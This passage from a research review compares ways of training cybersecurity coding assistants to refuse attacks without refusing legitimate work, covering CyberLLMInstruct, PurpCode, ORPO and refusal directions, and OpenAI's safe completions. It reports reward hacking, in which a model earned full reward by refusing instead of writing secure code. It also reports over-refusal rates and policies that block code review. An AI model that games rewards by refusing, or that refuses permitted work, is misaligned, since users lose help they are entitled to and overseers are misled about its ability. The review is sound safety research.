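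These refusals hindered an attempt to make training data safer, but they were not clearly false refusals. Each request contained a description of an attack and asked the model to reproduce it with additions, and an attacker could make the same request. A policy that judges requests by their content, without considering their purpose, might well forbid it.

The reworded data brought failure rates below those of the original models in six of the seven categories. The exception for all four models was misinformation. Llama 3 8B's failure rate in that category, for example, was 14.9% before fine-tuning, 19.7% after fine-tuning on the reworded data, and 72.9% after fine-tuning on the unaltered data.

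### Whether warnings make an answer safer

A reader who wants to misuse an answer can ignore its warning. Under the framework of Linder and colleagues, adding a paragraph about the law would not change how much an answer contributes to an attack, because the technical content is still there. Explaining how to detect the attack would increase the defensive benefit, so the revised answer may be better than the original while still giving an attacker everything the original did.

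The reworded records could have improved the test scores in two ways. The models may have continued to give harmful help but added warnings, which some tests might have counted as signs of safety, much as Kim and Kim's judge counted them as refusals. Or the models may have learned from the warnings to recognise dangerous requests and withhold help, which would be a real improvement in safety.

All four models took longest to complete the tests after fine-tuning and least time when trained on reworded data. Mistral, for example, took 69 minutes before fine-tuning, 112 minutes after it, and 65 minutes with the reworded data. ElZemity and colleagues say the time rose because the original models often refused quickly, while the tuned ones wrote detailed answers. They say the models trained on reworded data also gave detailed analysis, but more efficiently.

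That last explanation is doubtful, because a model that gives the same technical detail plus warnings, legal limits and advice for defenders should take longer than one that often refuses in a sentence. The shorter times suggest that the models trained on reworded data often refused or answered briefly. This makes it more likely that they did withhold help, but they may also have refused legitimate questions. The follow-up reports no test of false refusals and no CyberMetric scores for these models, so its claim that rewording preserved their technical usefulness is unproven.

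Even if the method works, it protects only developers who want to use it. The researchers acknowledge that anyone with the original dataset and an open model can skip the rewording.

### A rival explanation: the format of the answers

DeepSeek-R1 may have changed the answers' layout and phrasing as well as the warnings. Language models usually do this when they rewrite an answer, and these changes can affect safety on their own. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 on harmless datasets, then asked another Llama model to reformat the answers without changing their meaning. The new answers used Markdown headings and itemised lists.

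The researchers tested each model on 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 that included techniques for getting round refusals. A separate model judged whether each response was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of Llama-3's responses that were judged unsafe.

| Training data | Plain harmful questions | Disguised or altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 4.4% | 36.7% |
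| Medical questions | 15.3% | 95.8% |
| Medical questions, reformatted | 4.5% | 70.3% |
| Python code | 4.3% | 73.4% |
| Python code, reformatted | 2.7% | 36.7% |
| Science and engineering questions | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Science and engineering questions, reformatted | 1.5% | 32.2% |

Fine-tuning on Python code doubled the rate of unsafe responses to the altered questions. Reformatting the same code answers, without adding warnings or removing dangerous content, eliminated the increase. Li and colleagues suggest that an assistant keeps its safety training better when new examples have the answer structure it prefers.

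The effect of reformatting varied. The original Mistral model gave unsafe responses to 16% of the plain questions. Fine-tuning on medical data raised this to 41%, and reformatting the data lowered it only to 38%. For Qwen2, reformatting the code data slightly increased unsafe responses to plain questions.

Other incidental features of the data also had large effects. One dataset, about Singaporean culture, contained thousands of answers with phrases such as "as an AI". When Li and colleagues changed its answers to the format of the medical data but kept those phrases, Llama-3 responded unsafely to 34% of the altered questions, compared with 90% without the phrases. Removing role-play from the medical data lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 96% to 77%, and reformatting the data as well lowered it to 46%. Security datasets often ask the model to act as a penetration tester or a malware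 analyst, so their developers have reason to check for the same effect.

Given these results, the rewording experiment lacks a crucial comparison. It did not test models trained on CyberLLMInstruct answers that DeepSeek-R1 had rewritten in the same style but without the warnings, legal limits and defensive context. If those models had been equally safe, the warnings, limits and context would have been unnecessary.

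### Loss of safety without any security data

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attacks on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded more often after the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, film review sentiment, or code. Attacks succeeded even more often when the training data also contained harmful examples. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the weakened refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill while learning a new one.

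Researchers disagree about how likely users with harmless data are to produce a harmful model by accident. *DataRx* (2026) disputes an earlier finding that this is unlikely, arguing that the earlier work may have underestimated the risk of fine-tuning for a particular task. The choice of data may explain part of the disagreement. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes how earlier researchers deliberately selected harmless examples that affected a model much as harmful ones do, and fine-tuning on these made the model less safe.

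A rough calculation shows how an innocent example can have such an effect. Let *L*ₑ be the loss on a training example, *L*ᵤ the loss on some unsafe answer, and *η* the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A gradient, written ∇*L*, gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise a loss fastest. Training moves the weights by −*η*∇*L*ₑ, so the loss on the unsafe answer changes by approximately

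−*η* ∇*L*ₑ · ∇*L*ᵤ.

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the unsafe answer's loss falls, so the model becomes more likely to give that answer. This can happen even if the training example doesn't mention anything unsafe.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares gradients to find which training examples led models to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects after they learned to write insecure code. The gradients of the insecure examples aligned with those of the later harmful answers. In the best case, a score based on this alignment ranked a random insecure example above a random secure one about 86.5% of the time. The finding is relevant to training security assistants, but it concerns answers that supply insecure code rather than answers that repair insecure code in a request.

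The same study examined harmless-looking examples that its filter removed from general data. Failed attempts to use tools and direct responses were among the possible causes of weakened refusals. The direct responses fit what Qi and colleagues found about the first few tokens of a refusal. Thousands of new examples that begin with an answer may teach the model to begin the same way when it should refuse.

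It is therefore uncertain how much of the damage in the CyberLLMInstruct experiments came from the data being about security. Fine-tuning on Python code raised Llama-3's rate of unsafe responses to altered questions by 37 percentage points, and medical data raised it by 59. CyberLLMInstruct raised failure rates by 40 to 64 points, but in different tests, so the similarity proves little. Descriptions of attacks probably have some effect of their own, because Python code left Llama-3's responses to plain harmful questions almost unchanged, whereas CyberLLMInstruct contains examples of much of what a security policy would forbid.

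A fairer test, which neither CyberLLMInstruct study ran, would fine-tune copies of one assistant on three datasets of equal size, with answers of the same length and format. One dataset would describe attacks, one would cover patching and log analysis, and one would be unrelated to security. Every copy would then receive the same forbidden exploit requests and the same legitimate defensive ones.

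### Setting a limit for each safety example

The usual way to preserve refusals is to mix safety examples into the new data. *DataRx* cites evidence that a small number of these examples can keep refusals from weakening as much. But *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding more safety examples does not always improve safety, and that too many can make a model reject harmless requests. Ordinary SFT also averages the training loss over all the examples, so good results on common requests can hide failures on rare ones.

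Suppose a dataset contains four forbidden requests, and the losses on their refusals are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, for an average of 0.5. The model gives the refusal with a probability of about 90% when the loss is 0.1, but only 18% when it is 1.7. If the first three requests concern phishing and the fourth concerns an attack on a factory's control system, a developer who looked only at the average would miss the more dangerous weakness.

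Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set a limit for each example instead. Their method keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model on harmless requests, while requiring

*P*(refusal | *u*) ≥ *a* for every harmful request *u*, and

*P*(refusal | *h*) ≤ *b* for every harmless request *h*.

The developer chooses *a* and *b*. The second condition is especially useful for a security assistant because it directly limits false refusals during training.

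A minimum probability is equivalent to a maximum loss, so each condition can take the form *ℓ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, where *ℓ*ᵢ measures how badly the model does on example *i* and *t* is the limit. If *f*ᵢ is the part of the loss that keeps the model helpful, the method minimises the average over all *N* examples of

*f*ᵢ + *c* · max(0, *ℓ*ᵢ − *t* + *λ*ᵢ/2*c*)² − *λ*ᵢ²/4*c*.

The constant *c* sets how strongly training penalises violations. Each example also has its own multiplier, *λ*ᵢ, which rises while the example exceeds its limit and falls once it is safely within it. Training alternates between adjusting the model's weights and adjusting these multipliers. The pressure to reduce *ℓ*ᵢ is

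max(0, *λ*ᵢ + 2*c*(*ℓ*ᵢ − *t*)).

With *t* = 0.5, *c* = 1 and all the multipliers at zero, the three phishing requests receive no pressure because their losses are below the limit. The factory request receives a pressure of 2 × (1.7 − 0.5) = 2.4. If its loss stays above 0.5, its multiplier grows and the pressure can increase. The single weight that Xue and colleagues gave to all refusals could not adjust to each request in this way.

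Hounie and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using general instructions and about 12,000 safety examples. The model refused all the harmful prompts in a separate test set. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary instructions, fell by 5%, compared with 9% for the other methods at the same refusal rate.

A second safety test used a classifier to measure how many responses were harmless. The table also shows how far each model moved from the reference model on ordinary instructions (smaller is better).

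| Method | Harmless responses | Distance from the helpful model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for each example | 96% | 0.2 |
| Strict limit on the average | 78% | 5 |
| Looser limit on the average | 53% | 0.37 |
| Fixed penalty for unsafe answers | 71% | 1.9 |
| SafeDPO (a version of preference training), best result shown | 47% | 1 |

The result for the strict average is very uncertain, with a reported spread of ±30 percentage points. Still, tightening the average worked less well than setting individual limits, because the model moved much further from the helpful one and remained less safe.

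Correct labels matter more when each example has its own limit. If an expert wrongly marks a harmless question about port scanning as forbidden, training will push the model harder until it refuses the question. If two experts label the same request differently, the model cannot meet both limits, because it would have to refuse the request at least 90% of the time and at most 10% of the time. Hounie and colleagues offer a relaxed version that lets an example exceed its limit with a penalty. This could help with disputed or mistaken labels, but in the second safety test the relaxed versions gave harmless responses only 60% to 77% of the time. The researchers used no security data, so a developer would need to test whether a model trained this way can distinguish a request to repair a vulnerability from one to exploit it.

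## Experiments comparing imitation alone with imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) can directly penalise a model's own false refusals, which SFT cannot do. To measure what RL adds, researchers need to test the same model before training, after SFT and after RL. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests for coding assistants trained at the University of Illinois.

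The team developed the method for a contest that Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Five university teams built safe coding assistants, and five others built automated systems to attack them. Each assistant had to write code without vulnerabilities and refuse to help with attacks. Illinois placed first among the defending teams.

### PurpCode's rules and checks

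Liu and colleagues first wrote rules for the model that would generate the training examples. Behavioural guidelines require it to work out what the user wants and then help fully, help with the safe part, or refuse. A safety policy forbids vulnerable code and practical help with attacks, but allows general explanations of security. The CWE catalogue's 943 entries are too many for one prompt, so the model receives coding hints only about the vulnerabilities that a given request is likely to produce. If a user wants code that loads a YAML file, for example, the model should mention the risk in its reasoning and choose the safe loader.

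Automatic checks then decide whether an answer is good enough to imitate or reward.

| What the check looks for | How it works |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | CodeGuru, an Amazon program, inspects Python code without running it |
| Help with attacks | An LLM judge applies a detailed rubric |
| Ordinary code that does not work | The researchers run the code against test cases |
| False refusals of basic security questions | An LLM judge accepts only answers it classes as appropriate |

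Under the rubric for help with attacks, a disclaimer does not make harmful assistance acceptable, so the warnings that ElZemity and colleagues added to their training answers would not have been enough to pass this judge.

Code that passes CodeGuru may still be unsafe. When Liu and colleagues ran CodeGuru on code from several models, it detected 11 of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. Another analyser, CodeQL, detected four.

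### Imitating verified reasoning

For each request in the SFT stage, a model was given the rules and wrote eight responses. If any passed the relevant checks, Liu and colleagues kept one and trained on its safety analysis and final answer. They then used a larger set of requests for RL.

| Type of request | SFT samples | RL samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks likely to produce vulnerabilities | 12,000 | 78,000 |
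| Requests for malicious assistance | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Ordinary programming | 8,000 | 46,000 |
| Basic security questions | 4,000 | 11,000 |

By default, the model learns from examples it wrote itself. These should be easier for it to imitate than a human expert's answers, since it has already produced them when given the rules.

PurpCode removes the coding hints and detailed instructions from its training records but keeps a short version of the safety policy, whereas OpenAI's deliberative alignment deletes the policy. Every model in the main tests also received the short policy, so the results do not show whether PurpCode would follow the policy without seeing it.

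### Why a refusal earns 0.8

In the RL stage, the model writes several answers to each request, and the checks give each answer a reward. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares its reward *r* with those of the other answers to the same request:

advantage = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Liu and colleagues at first gave every answer a reward of either 0 or 1. In the secure-coding tasks, the model learned that an answer with no code always counted as secure. It could therefore reliably earn full marks by refusing, without learning to write secure code, a failure known as reward hacking.

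The researchers then reserved the full reward of 1 for answers that contained secure code. A refusal without code earned 0.8, and vulnerable code still earned 0. They kept a reward for refusals because some coding requests are malicious and they considered a refusal better than vulnerable code.

The difference of 0.2 has more effect than it might seem to, because the formula compares answers within a group. The table shows the calculation for two invented groups of four answers.

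| Answers to one request | Advantage of secure code | Advantage of a refusal | Advantage of vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secure, two refusals, one vulnerable | 0.91 | 0.39 | −1.69 |
| Three secure, one refusal | 0.58 | −1.73 | None written |

Training still encourages refusals in the first group, because their reward is above the group's average. In the second group, where the model can usually write secure code, training strongly discourages refusals. If refusals earned 1, all four answers in the second group would have the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them.

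If the model writes secure code with probability *s* when it tries, its expected reward for trying is *s*. Trying therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing only if *s* is above 0.8. A model that succeeds 70% of the time would do better by refusing, even when the request is legitimate. Refusing an ordinary programming task or a basic security question earns no reward, so those parts of the data discourage false refusals more strongly. Unlike OpenAI's reward for partial help, this reward does not otherwise measure how much an answer helps.

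### Results for the 14-billion-parameter model

Liu and colleagues used two security-related tests of false refusals. CyberSecEval FRR (false refusal rate) has 750 legitimate requests for code and scripts that a model might misclassify as attacks. XSCode, which the team created, has 589 short requests for ordinary software features that use terms associated with vulnerabilities. An invented example is a request for a function that builds a "raw query" from "user input" for a sales report. Six graduate students chose the XSCode prompts from more than 3,000 candidates.

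The comparison also included two earlier methods for training models to write secure code. SafeCoder uses a specialised loss to fine-tune a model on contrasting secure and insecure samples, and ProSec focuses on improving the training data. All the figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test and what it counts | Original model | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode after SFT | PurpCode after RL |
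|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval FRR: legitimate requests answered | 90.1 | 26.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 97.9 |
| XSCode: requests answered with secure code | 83.9 | 51.1 | 96.3 | 84.7 | 97.3 |
| CyberSecEval coding tasks: secure code | 64.9 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| CodeLMSec: secure code | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| CWEval: code that is secure and works | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
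| CyberSecEval MITRE: no harmful assistance | 99.1 | 99.5 | 82.5 | 99.1 | 96.2 |

SafeCoder's code was almost always secure on CodeLMSec, but it gave acceptable answers to only about a quarter of the legitimate requests in CyberSecEval FRR. Liu and colleagues conclude that its safety depends largely on refusing. Some of the unacceptable responses may have been poor answers rather than refusals, since the judge also rejects irrelevant responses and SafeCoder's score on a general programming test fell from 79.9% to 48.8%.

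On XSCode, SFT raised PurpCode's score by less than a point and RL raised it by 12.6 points. An XSCode answer must contain secure code as well as avoid refusal, so RL's gain could come from better code rather than fewer refusals. On XSTest, which counts only refusals, SFT raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 86.8% to 93.4%, and RL raised it to 96.8%. SFT therefore did more than RL to reduce false refusals of general requests. On CyberSecEval FRR, the two stages contributed about equally.

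RL improved the security of the code much more than SFT did. It raised the CodeLMSec score by 44 points, after SFT had raised it by 15. The score on CWEval, which also requires the code to work, did not improve during RL. CWEval scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests a set of only about 25 tasks, so the benchmark could easily miss a moderate improvement.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the training method, because the RL stage used more than four times as many samples as the SFT stage and Liu and colleagues did not train a model on the larger set by imitation alone. They also do not report full results for RL without SFT. In a preliminary experiment, they found RL alone ineffective because the original model could not produce safety reasoning good enough for RL to build on. SFT therefore gave the model a way of reasoning that RL could improve.

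How requests were chosen for RL also changed the results. If all the answers to a request earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that request. An existing method, DAPO, draws batches of requests until it has enough useful ones and discards any surplus. Liu and colleagues instead used each batch to adjust the size of the next and kept every useful request. Starting from the same SFT model, their method raised the CyberSecEval FRR score from 93.9% to 97.9%, while DAPO's sampling lowered it to 93.5%. The smaller gains from RL may therefore depend on details of the procedure, or on chance differences between training runs.

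### A larger model that refused more after SFT

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model of 32 billion parameters, and this time SFT made false refusals much more common.

| Test | Original model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval FRR | 84.4 | 62.5 | 92.7 |
| XSCode | 86.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 |
| CyberSecEval coding tasks | 64.8 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| CodeLMSec | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
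| CWEval | 40.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| CyberSecEval MITRE | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.2 |

The original model failed to give acceptable answers to about 117 of the 750 legitimate requests in CyberSecEval FRR. The SFT model failed on 281 and the RL model on 55.

Liu and colleagues do not explain the increase after SFT. One plausible cause is that their filter let too many refusals into the SFT data. An answer that contains no code passes CodeGuru, and a refusal would normally pass a judge that checks for harmful assistance. They describe the lower reward for refusals only as part of RL, so it would not have removed refusals from the SFT examples. The 14-billion-parameter model may have avoided this problem because it wrote its own, different examples.

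RL reversed the damage, and some of its benefits extended beyond the training data. Liu and colleagues concentrated on Python, but the share of secure Java code also rose, from 48.5% to 53.3% after SFT and to 83.0% after RL. The share of secure C code rose less, from 56.4% to 58.1% after SFT and to 66.1% after RL.

### What the policy forbids and the tests miss

In the main tests, Liu and colleagues showed every model a policy that is unsuitable for a defensive assistant. It forbids any "explanation of how to conduct malicious cyberactivity including identifying code vulnerabilities", which rules out code review if taken literally. The policy also forbids showing vulnerable code for educational purposes, so a model could not quote an unsafe line to explain what is wrong with it.

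The instructions for writing SFT examples go further, requiring the model to check any code the user supplies and refuse at once if it finds a vulnerability. The developer in the earlier YAML example who asks whether a function is ready for release would then get no review, because the function is unsafe. A later step allows the model to help with the safe part of a request, so the trained model may not always behave this way.

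The false-refusal tests would probably not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues excluded requests for scanners and other security tools when generating candidates for XSCode, because such tools can be dual-use. XSCode therefore tests whether alarming words lead the model to refuse ordinary programming requests, and it leaves out most of a defender's work. CyberSecEval FRR is closer to that work, but its prompts ask for new code or scripts, whereas a reviewer needs the model to examine existing code.

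The policy also makes the CyberSecEval FRR scores harder to interpret. Its list of allowed content includes scripts for harmless tasks that "do not involve cybersecurity". A model that declines a request for a network-scanning script may therefore be following its instructions, but the test counts this as a false refusal. Some of the 32-billion-parameter model's extra refusals after SFT could have come from stricter obedience to a bad policy. The researchers could have checked this by repeating the test with a policy that permits defensive scripts and code review.

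The test of harmful assistance, CyberSecEval MITRE, has the opposite weakness, because almost every model passes it. It contains 1,000 requests for help with ATT&CK techniques. Liu and colleagues replaced its original judge, which they found too readily classified general explanations as help with an attack. With the new judge, the finished 32-billion-parameter model and five models from other developers all gave safe answers at least 96.8% of the time. The original model scored 98.0% before any PurpCode training, which left little room for improvement.

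The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on this test, giving about nine harmful answers after SFT and 38 after RL. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to randomness. The choice of test prompts alone would rarely produce a difference this large, but variation between training runs could. The model trained with DAPO's sampling scored higher than the standard version on MITRE (99.2% against 96.2%) but lower on attacks from the contest (93.5% against 96.8%). Differences of three or four points between single training runs are therefore weak evidence that one method is safer.

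### Imitation, reasoning and preferences on general safety data

PurpCode's SFT examples contain reasoning, so its results cannot show how RL compares with imitating answers alone. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, isolated the effect of reasoning by training three base models in different ways. One version learned from ordinary answers and another from answers preceded by reasons for the safety decision. Both used 16,000 general and 4,000 safety prompts, none of them specifically about security.

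A third version used odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains on a preferred and a rejected answer to each request. For a request *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻, its loss is

*L*(SFT) − *β* log *σ*(log [odds(*y*⁺ | *x*) / odds(*y*⁻ | *x*)]).

The odds of an answer are its probability *P* divided by 1 − *P*, *β* sets the weight of the comparison, and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, so ORPO keeps imitation and adds a comparison. Unlike the RL in PurpCode, ORPO uses answers that the developers collected in advance.

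In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that received harmful answers. The second is the percentage of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 / 6.0 | 47.8 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1 / 0.4 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 31.6 |
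| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 / 17.2 | 35.3 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

Ordinary SFT taught the three models to refuse, but it produced the most false refusals in each, and the models still answered many disguised requests. Adding reasoning to the examples reduced false refusals in every model, with the largest reduction in Gemma. This agrees with Si and colleagues' results from training on reflections. ORPO best prevented harmful answers to disguised requests, but models trained with it still refused about a third of the harmless prompts.

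Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as fixed, but this holds only for the two forms of SFT. ORPO needs rejected answers, so the researchers trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, which may explain some of its advantage. They also detected false refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could miss an unusually worded refusal.

### How training changed the computation of a refusal

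Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that cause it to refuse. The models' layers contain attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The researchers ran a model on a harmful request, replaced the activity of one part with its activity on a harmless request, and measured the change. They repeated this for 256 pairs of requests.

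Let *D* be the difference between the model's scores for its most likely refusing and complying tokens. The effect of a replacement is

(*D*(after replacement) − *D*(harmful request)) / (*D*(harmless request) − *D*(harmful request)).

An effect of 1 means that replacing the part shifted the model's preference all the way to what it was on the harmless request, and 0 means that the replacement made no difference. A negative effect means that the replacement strengthened the refusal.

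In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after ordinary SFT, at −0.33. The negative value means that the head's normal activity worked against refusal. After SFT with reasoning, that head's effect shrank to −0.20, and a feed-forward block in the last layer had an effect of 0.90. ORPO spread the effects over several feed-forward blocks. In Gemma, ordinary SFT and ORPO both produced many parts with similar effects, while SFT with reasoning produced a more uneven pattern.

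The researchers also calculated each model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after SFT with reasoning. Training with reasoning therefore seems to change how a model arrives at a refusal as well as how it words one.

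These measurements suggest that developers can adjust a model that refuses too often by shifting its internal activity along the refusal direction while it runs. When Nguyen and colleagues did this to the ORPO version of Gemma, false refusals fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, and harmful answers rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. This worked less well on Qwen after ordinary SFT, where false refusals fell from 63.6% to 44.0% but harmful answers rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. Shifting Llama's activity towards refusal quickly destroyed its ability to answer general-knowledge questions.

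None of the three training methods produced refusals that simultaneously relied on many parts of the network, could be adjusted without reducing other abilities, and could be corrected by changing one part. Nguyen and colleagues call this a trilemma, though it describes only the methods and models they tested. Their measurements were also somewhat unstable. In two runs under matched conditions, the same Gemma model refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one run and answered them in the other.

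### Entries in the Amazon challenge

For the contest, the Illinois team applied PurpCode to an 8-billion-parameter model supplied by Amazon. Liu and colleagues report in the contest version of *PurpCode* that the model withstood 32.8% of the attacking conversations from the third tournament before safety training, 66.7% after SFT, and 81.3% after RL and simple text filters. SFT added about 34 percentage points and the later steps about 15, of which the filters accounted for only one.

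Liu and colleagues considered this model too small to write good reasoning examples for itself, so they used DeepSeek-R1 to write them. They also left requests for malicious assistance out of the RL data, so the model was directly trained to refuse such requests only through imitation. RL probably helped mostly by making the model's code more secure.

Zeng, Dabas and colleagues (2025) at Virginia Tech combined SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Data is All You Need (Almost)* describes their final collection of about 117,000 examples, of which 14% were refusals of malicious requests. Another 5,469 examples were malicious requests changed just enough to make them legitimate. For instance, a request for a ransomware attack became a request to explain such attacks in general terms and describe how to reduce the risk.

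The table shows successive versions of the model. The test of legitimate requests is hard because each request comes at the end of a conversation that already includes an attempted attack.

| Version | Legitimate requests answered | Single malicious requests that received code | Coding requests that produced vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.3% | 77.0% | 27.8% |
| First SFT model | 71.1% | 6.7% | 14.4% |
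| Second SFT model | 59.3% | 2.2% | 10.7% |
| Second SFT model, then DPO | 76.3% | 0.8% | 6.9% |
| Final system of two SFT models | 96.6% | 1.4% | 6.7% |

Each of the first two rounds of SFT made the model safer on single requests but increased false refusals. DPO recovered 17 of the 39 percentage points lost on legitimate requests and also reduced harmful compliance. It helped much less against attacks spread over several turns, where the failure rate fell only from 62.7% to 61.0%. The measure of malicious help is crude because it detects only Python code and would miss a harmful explanation in words.

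For the final system, Zeng and colleagues used two specialist models trained by SFT on a larger dataset, rather than the DPO model. They trained one with more examples of refusing malicious requests and the other with more examples of writing secure code. Each request goes first to the refusal specialist, which generates up to 100 tokens. If these contain a word such as "sorry" or "cannot", the system returns a stock refusal. Otherwise, the coding specialist generates the answer. This rule could block a legitimate explanation that a safe YAML loader "cannot" create arbitrary objects.

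Zeng and colleagues conclude that improving the data mattered more than adding DPO. The final system shows that SFT need not cause many false refusals, but its developers changed both the data and the architecture after the DPO experiment, so the improvement could have come from either change. They did not test DPO on the larger dataset. On HumanEval, a public programming test, the final system solved 73.8% of the problems, compared with 94.0% for the first SFT model.

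The contest's runner-up, from Czech Technical University, kept preference training in its final model. *AlquistCoder* (Kobza, Černý and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's 3.8-billion-parameter assistant, which learned from examples of secure coding and refusal, first through SFT and then through DPO. The result suggests that a small model can do well in such a contest with preference training and no RL. The Virginia Tech team won one of the earlier tournaments with an approach centred on SFT.

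## Training and testing partial answers to dual-use requests

The Virginia Tech system returns either a stock refusal or a full answer. Many dual-use security requests call for a partial answer, because some of the information would help a defender and some would mainly help an attacker. A safe completion gives as much help as the written policy permits and withholds the rest. OpenAI began training models to write such answers with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the training method.

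They illustrate the problem with two prompts about igniting a firework material from a distance. Both ask for the same technical figures, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second in one sentence. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had found a similar weakness in cybersecurity, where neutral wording made models more likely to comply. GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the first prompt. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft questions for a supplier.

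### Examples of three kinds of answer

OpenAI generates the SFT examples much as it did for deliberative alignment, by showing a model the policy and then deleting the policy from the resulting examples. The model previously chose between complying and refusing, but now chooses among three kinds of response.

| Response | When to use it | Invented security example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The request is harmless | Explain how to install a server update |
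| Restricted answer | The subject is sensitive, but some help is allowed | Describe in general terms how intruders move between machines |
| Refusal with alternatives | Even a partial answer would be unsafe | Decline to break into a company's server, and offer to help report the flaw |

In a sample record published by Yuan and colleagues, a user asks about walking out of a shop with earbuds after paying only for gum. The answer begins "I can't give you advice on how to take things without paying", then mentions the law and suggests saving up. The refusal statement comes before the rationale, and this order caused the most false refusals in Kim and Kim's experiments. The effect may be weaker here because the statement names the action and the model reasons about the request before answering.

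### Helpfulness multiplied by safety

In the RL stage, one reward model scores the answer's safety, *s*, and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

An answer that fully follows the policy scores 1 for safety, a severe or definite violation scores 0, and a borderline one scores in between. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving clear reasons for declining and useful alternatives.

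Suppose a company has just patched a flaw that let outsiders into its file-transfer server without a password. A user asks how the flaw works and how attackers use it. The table gives invented scores for three answers.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| How to find affected servers, update them and check for intruders | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
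| A full explanation with a working exploit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for safety alone would score the first two answers equally. PurpCode gives a fixed reward of 0.8 for refusing a coding task, so it would also score a bare refusal the same as one that offers useful alternatives.

Multiplying the scores does not rule out every violation. If an added detail raised the second answer's helpfulness to 1 and lowered its safety to 0.85, the reward would rise from 0.8 to 0.85. Extra detail increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger factor than it lowers safety. Yuan and colleagues describe the policy as a strict constraint, but how strict it is in practice depends on how much the safety model penalizes borderline answers.

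### Meaningful facilitation

Under OpenAI's earlier policy, a model refused any prompt that asked for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled such a request. The newer policy forbids meaningful facilitation, defined as answers that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful action. Giving step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosing sensitive data and suggesting new ideas can all count. For example, a model may give a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft, but not targeted, practical help with stealing a car.

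Under this policy, the model should still refuse users who clearly state an intention to cause harm, even when they ask for general information that it would give to someone else.

Deciding whether an answer "materially" lowers a barrier takes judgement, and so does rating its contribution to an attack in Linder and colleagues' framework. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) offers a more concrete measure for security, rating a proof of concept by how much work an attacker would still have to do after receiving it.

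| Level | What the proof of concept provides |
|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that an attacker can reach the flaw, such as a crash |
| 2 | Limited control, such as a small overwrite of memory |
| 3 | A powerful, reusable ability, such as writing anywhere in memory |
| 4 | The attack itself, or something that needs only trivial changes |

Three security experts rated the proofs of concept for 430 vulnerabilities. Two experts' ratings matched exactly 52.5% of the time and fell on the same side of the line between levels 2 and 3 in 82.4% of cases. A policy that uses only that dividing line would be easier to apply consistently, though experts would still disagree about more than one case in six.

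Saebo and colleagues also tested whether the levels predict how much a proof of concept helps a model write an exploit. They asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro to write exploits with and without one. At level 4, the proof of concept raised DeepSeek's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27, and MiMo's from 21 to 26. At level 3, DeepSeek went from 14 to 17 out of 24, and MiMo from 11 to 18. The researchers saw the effect jump between levels 2 and 3, so they treat the lower two levels as safe.

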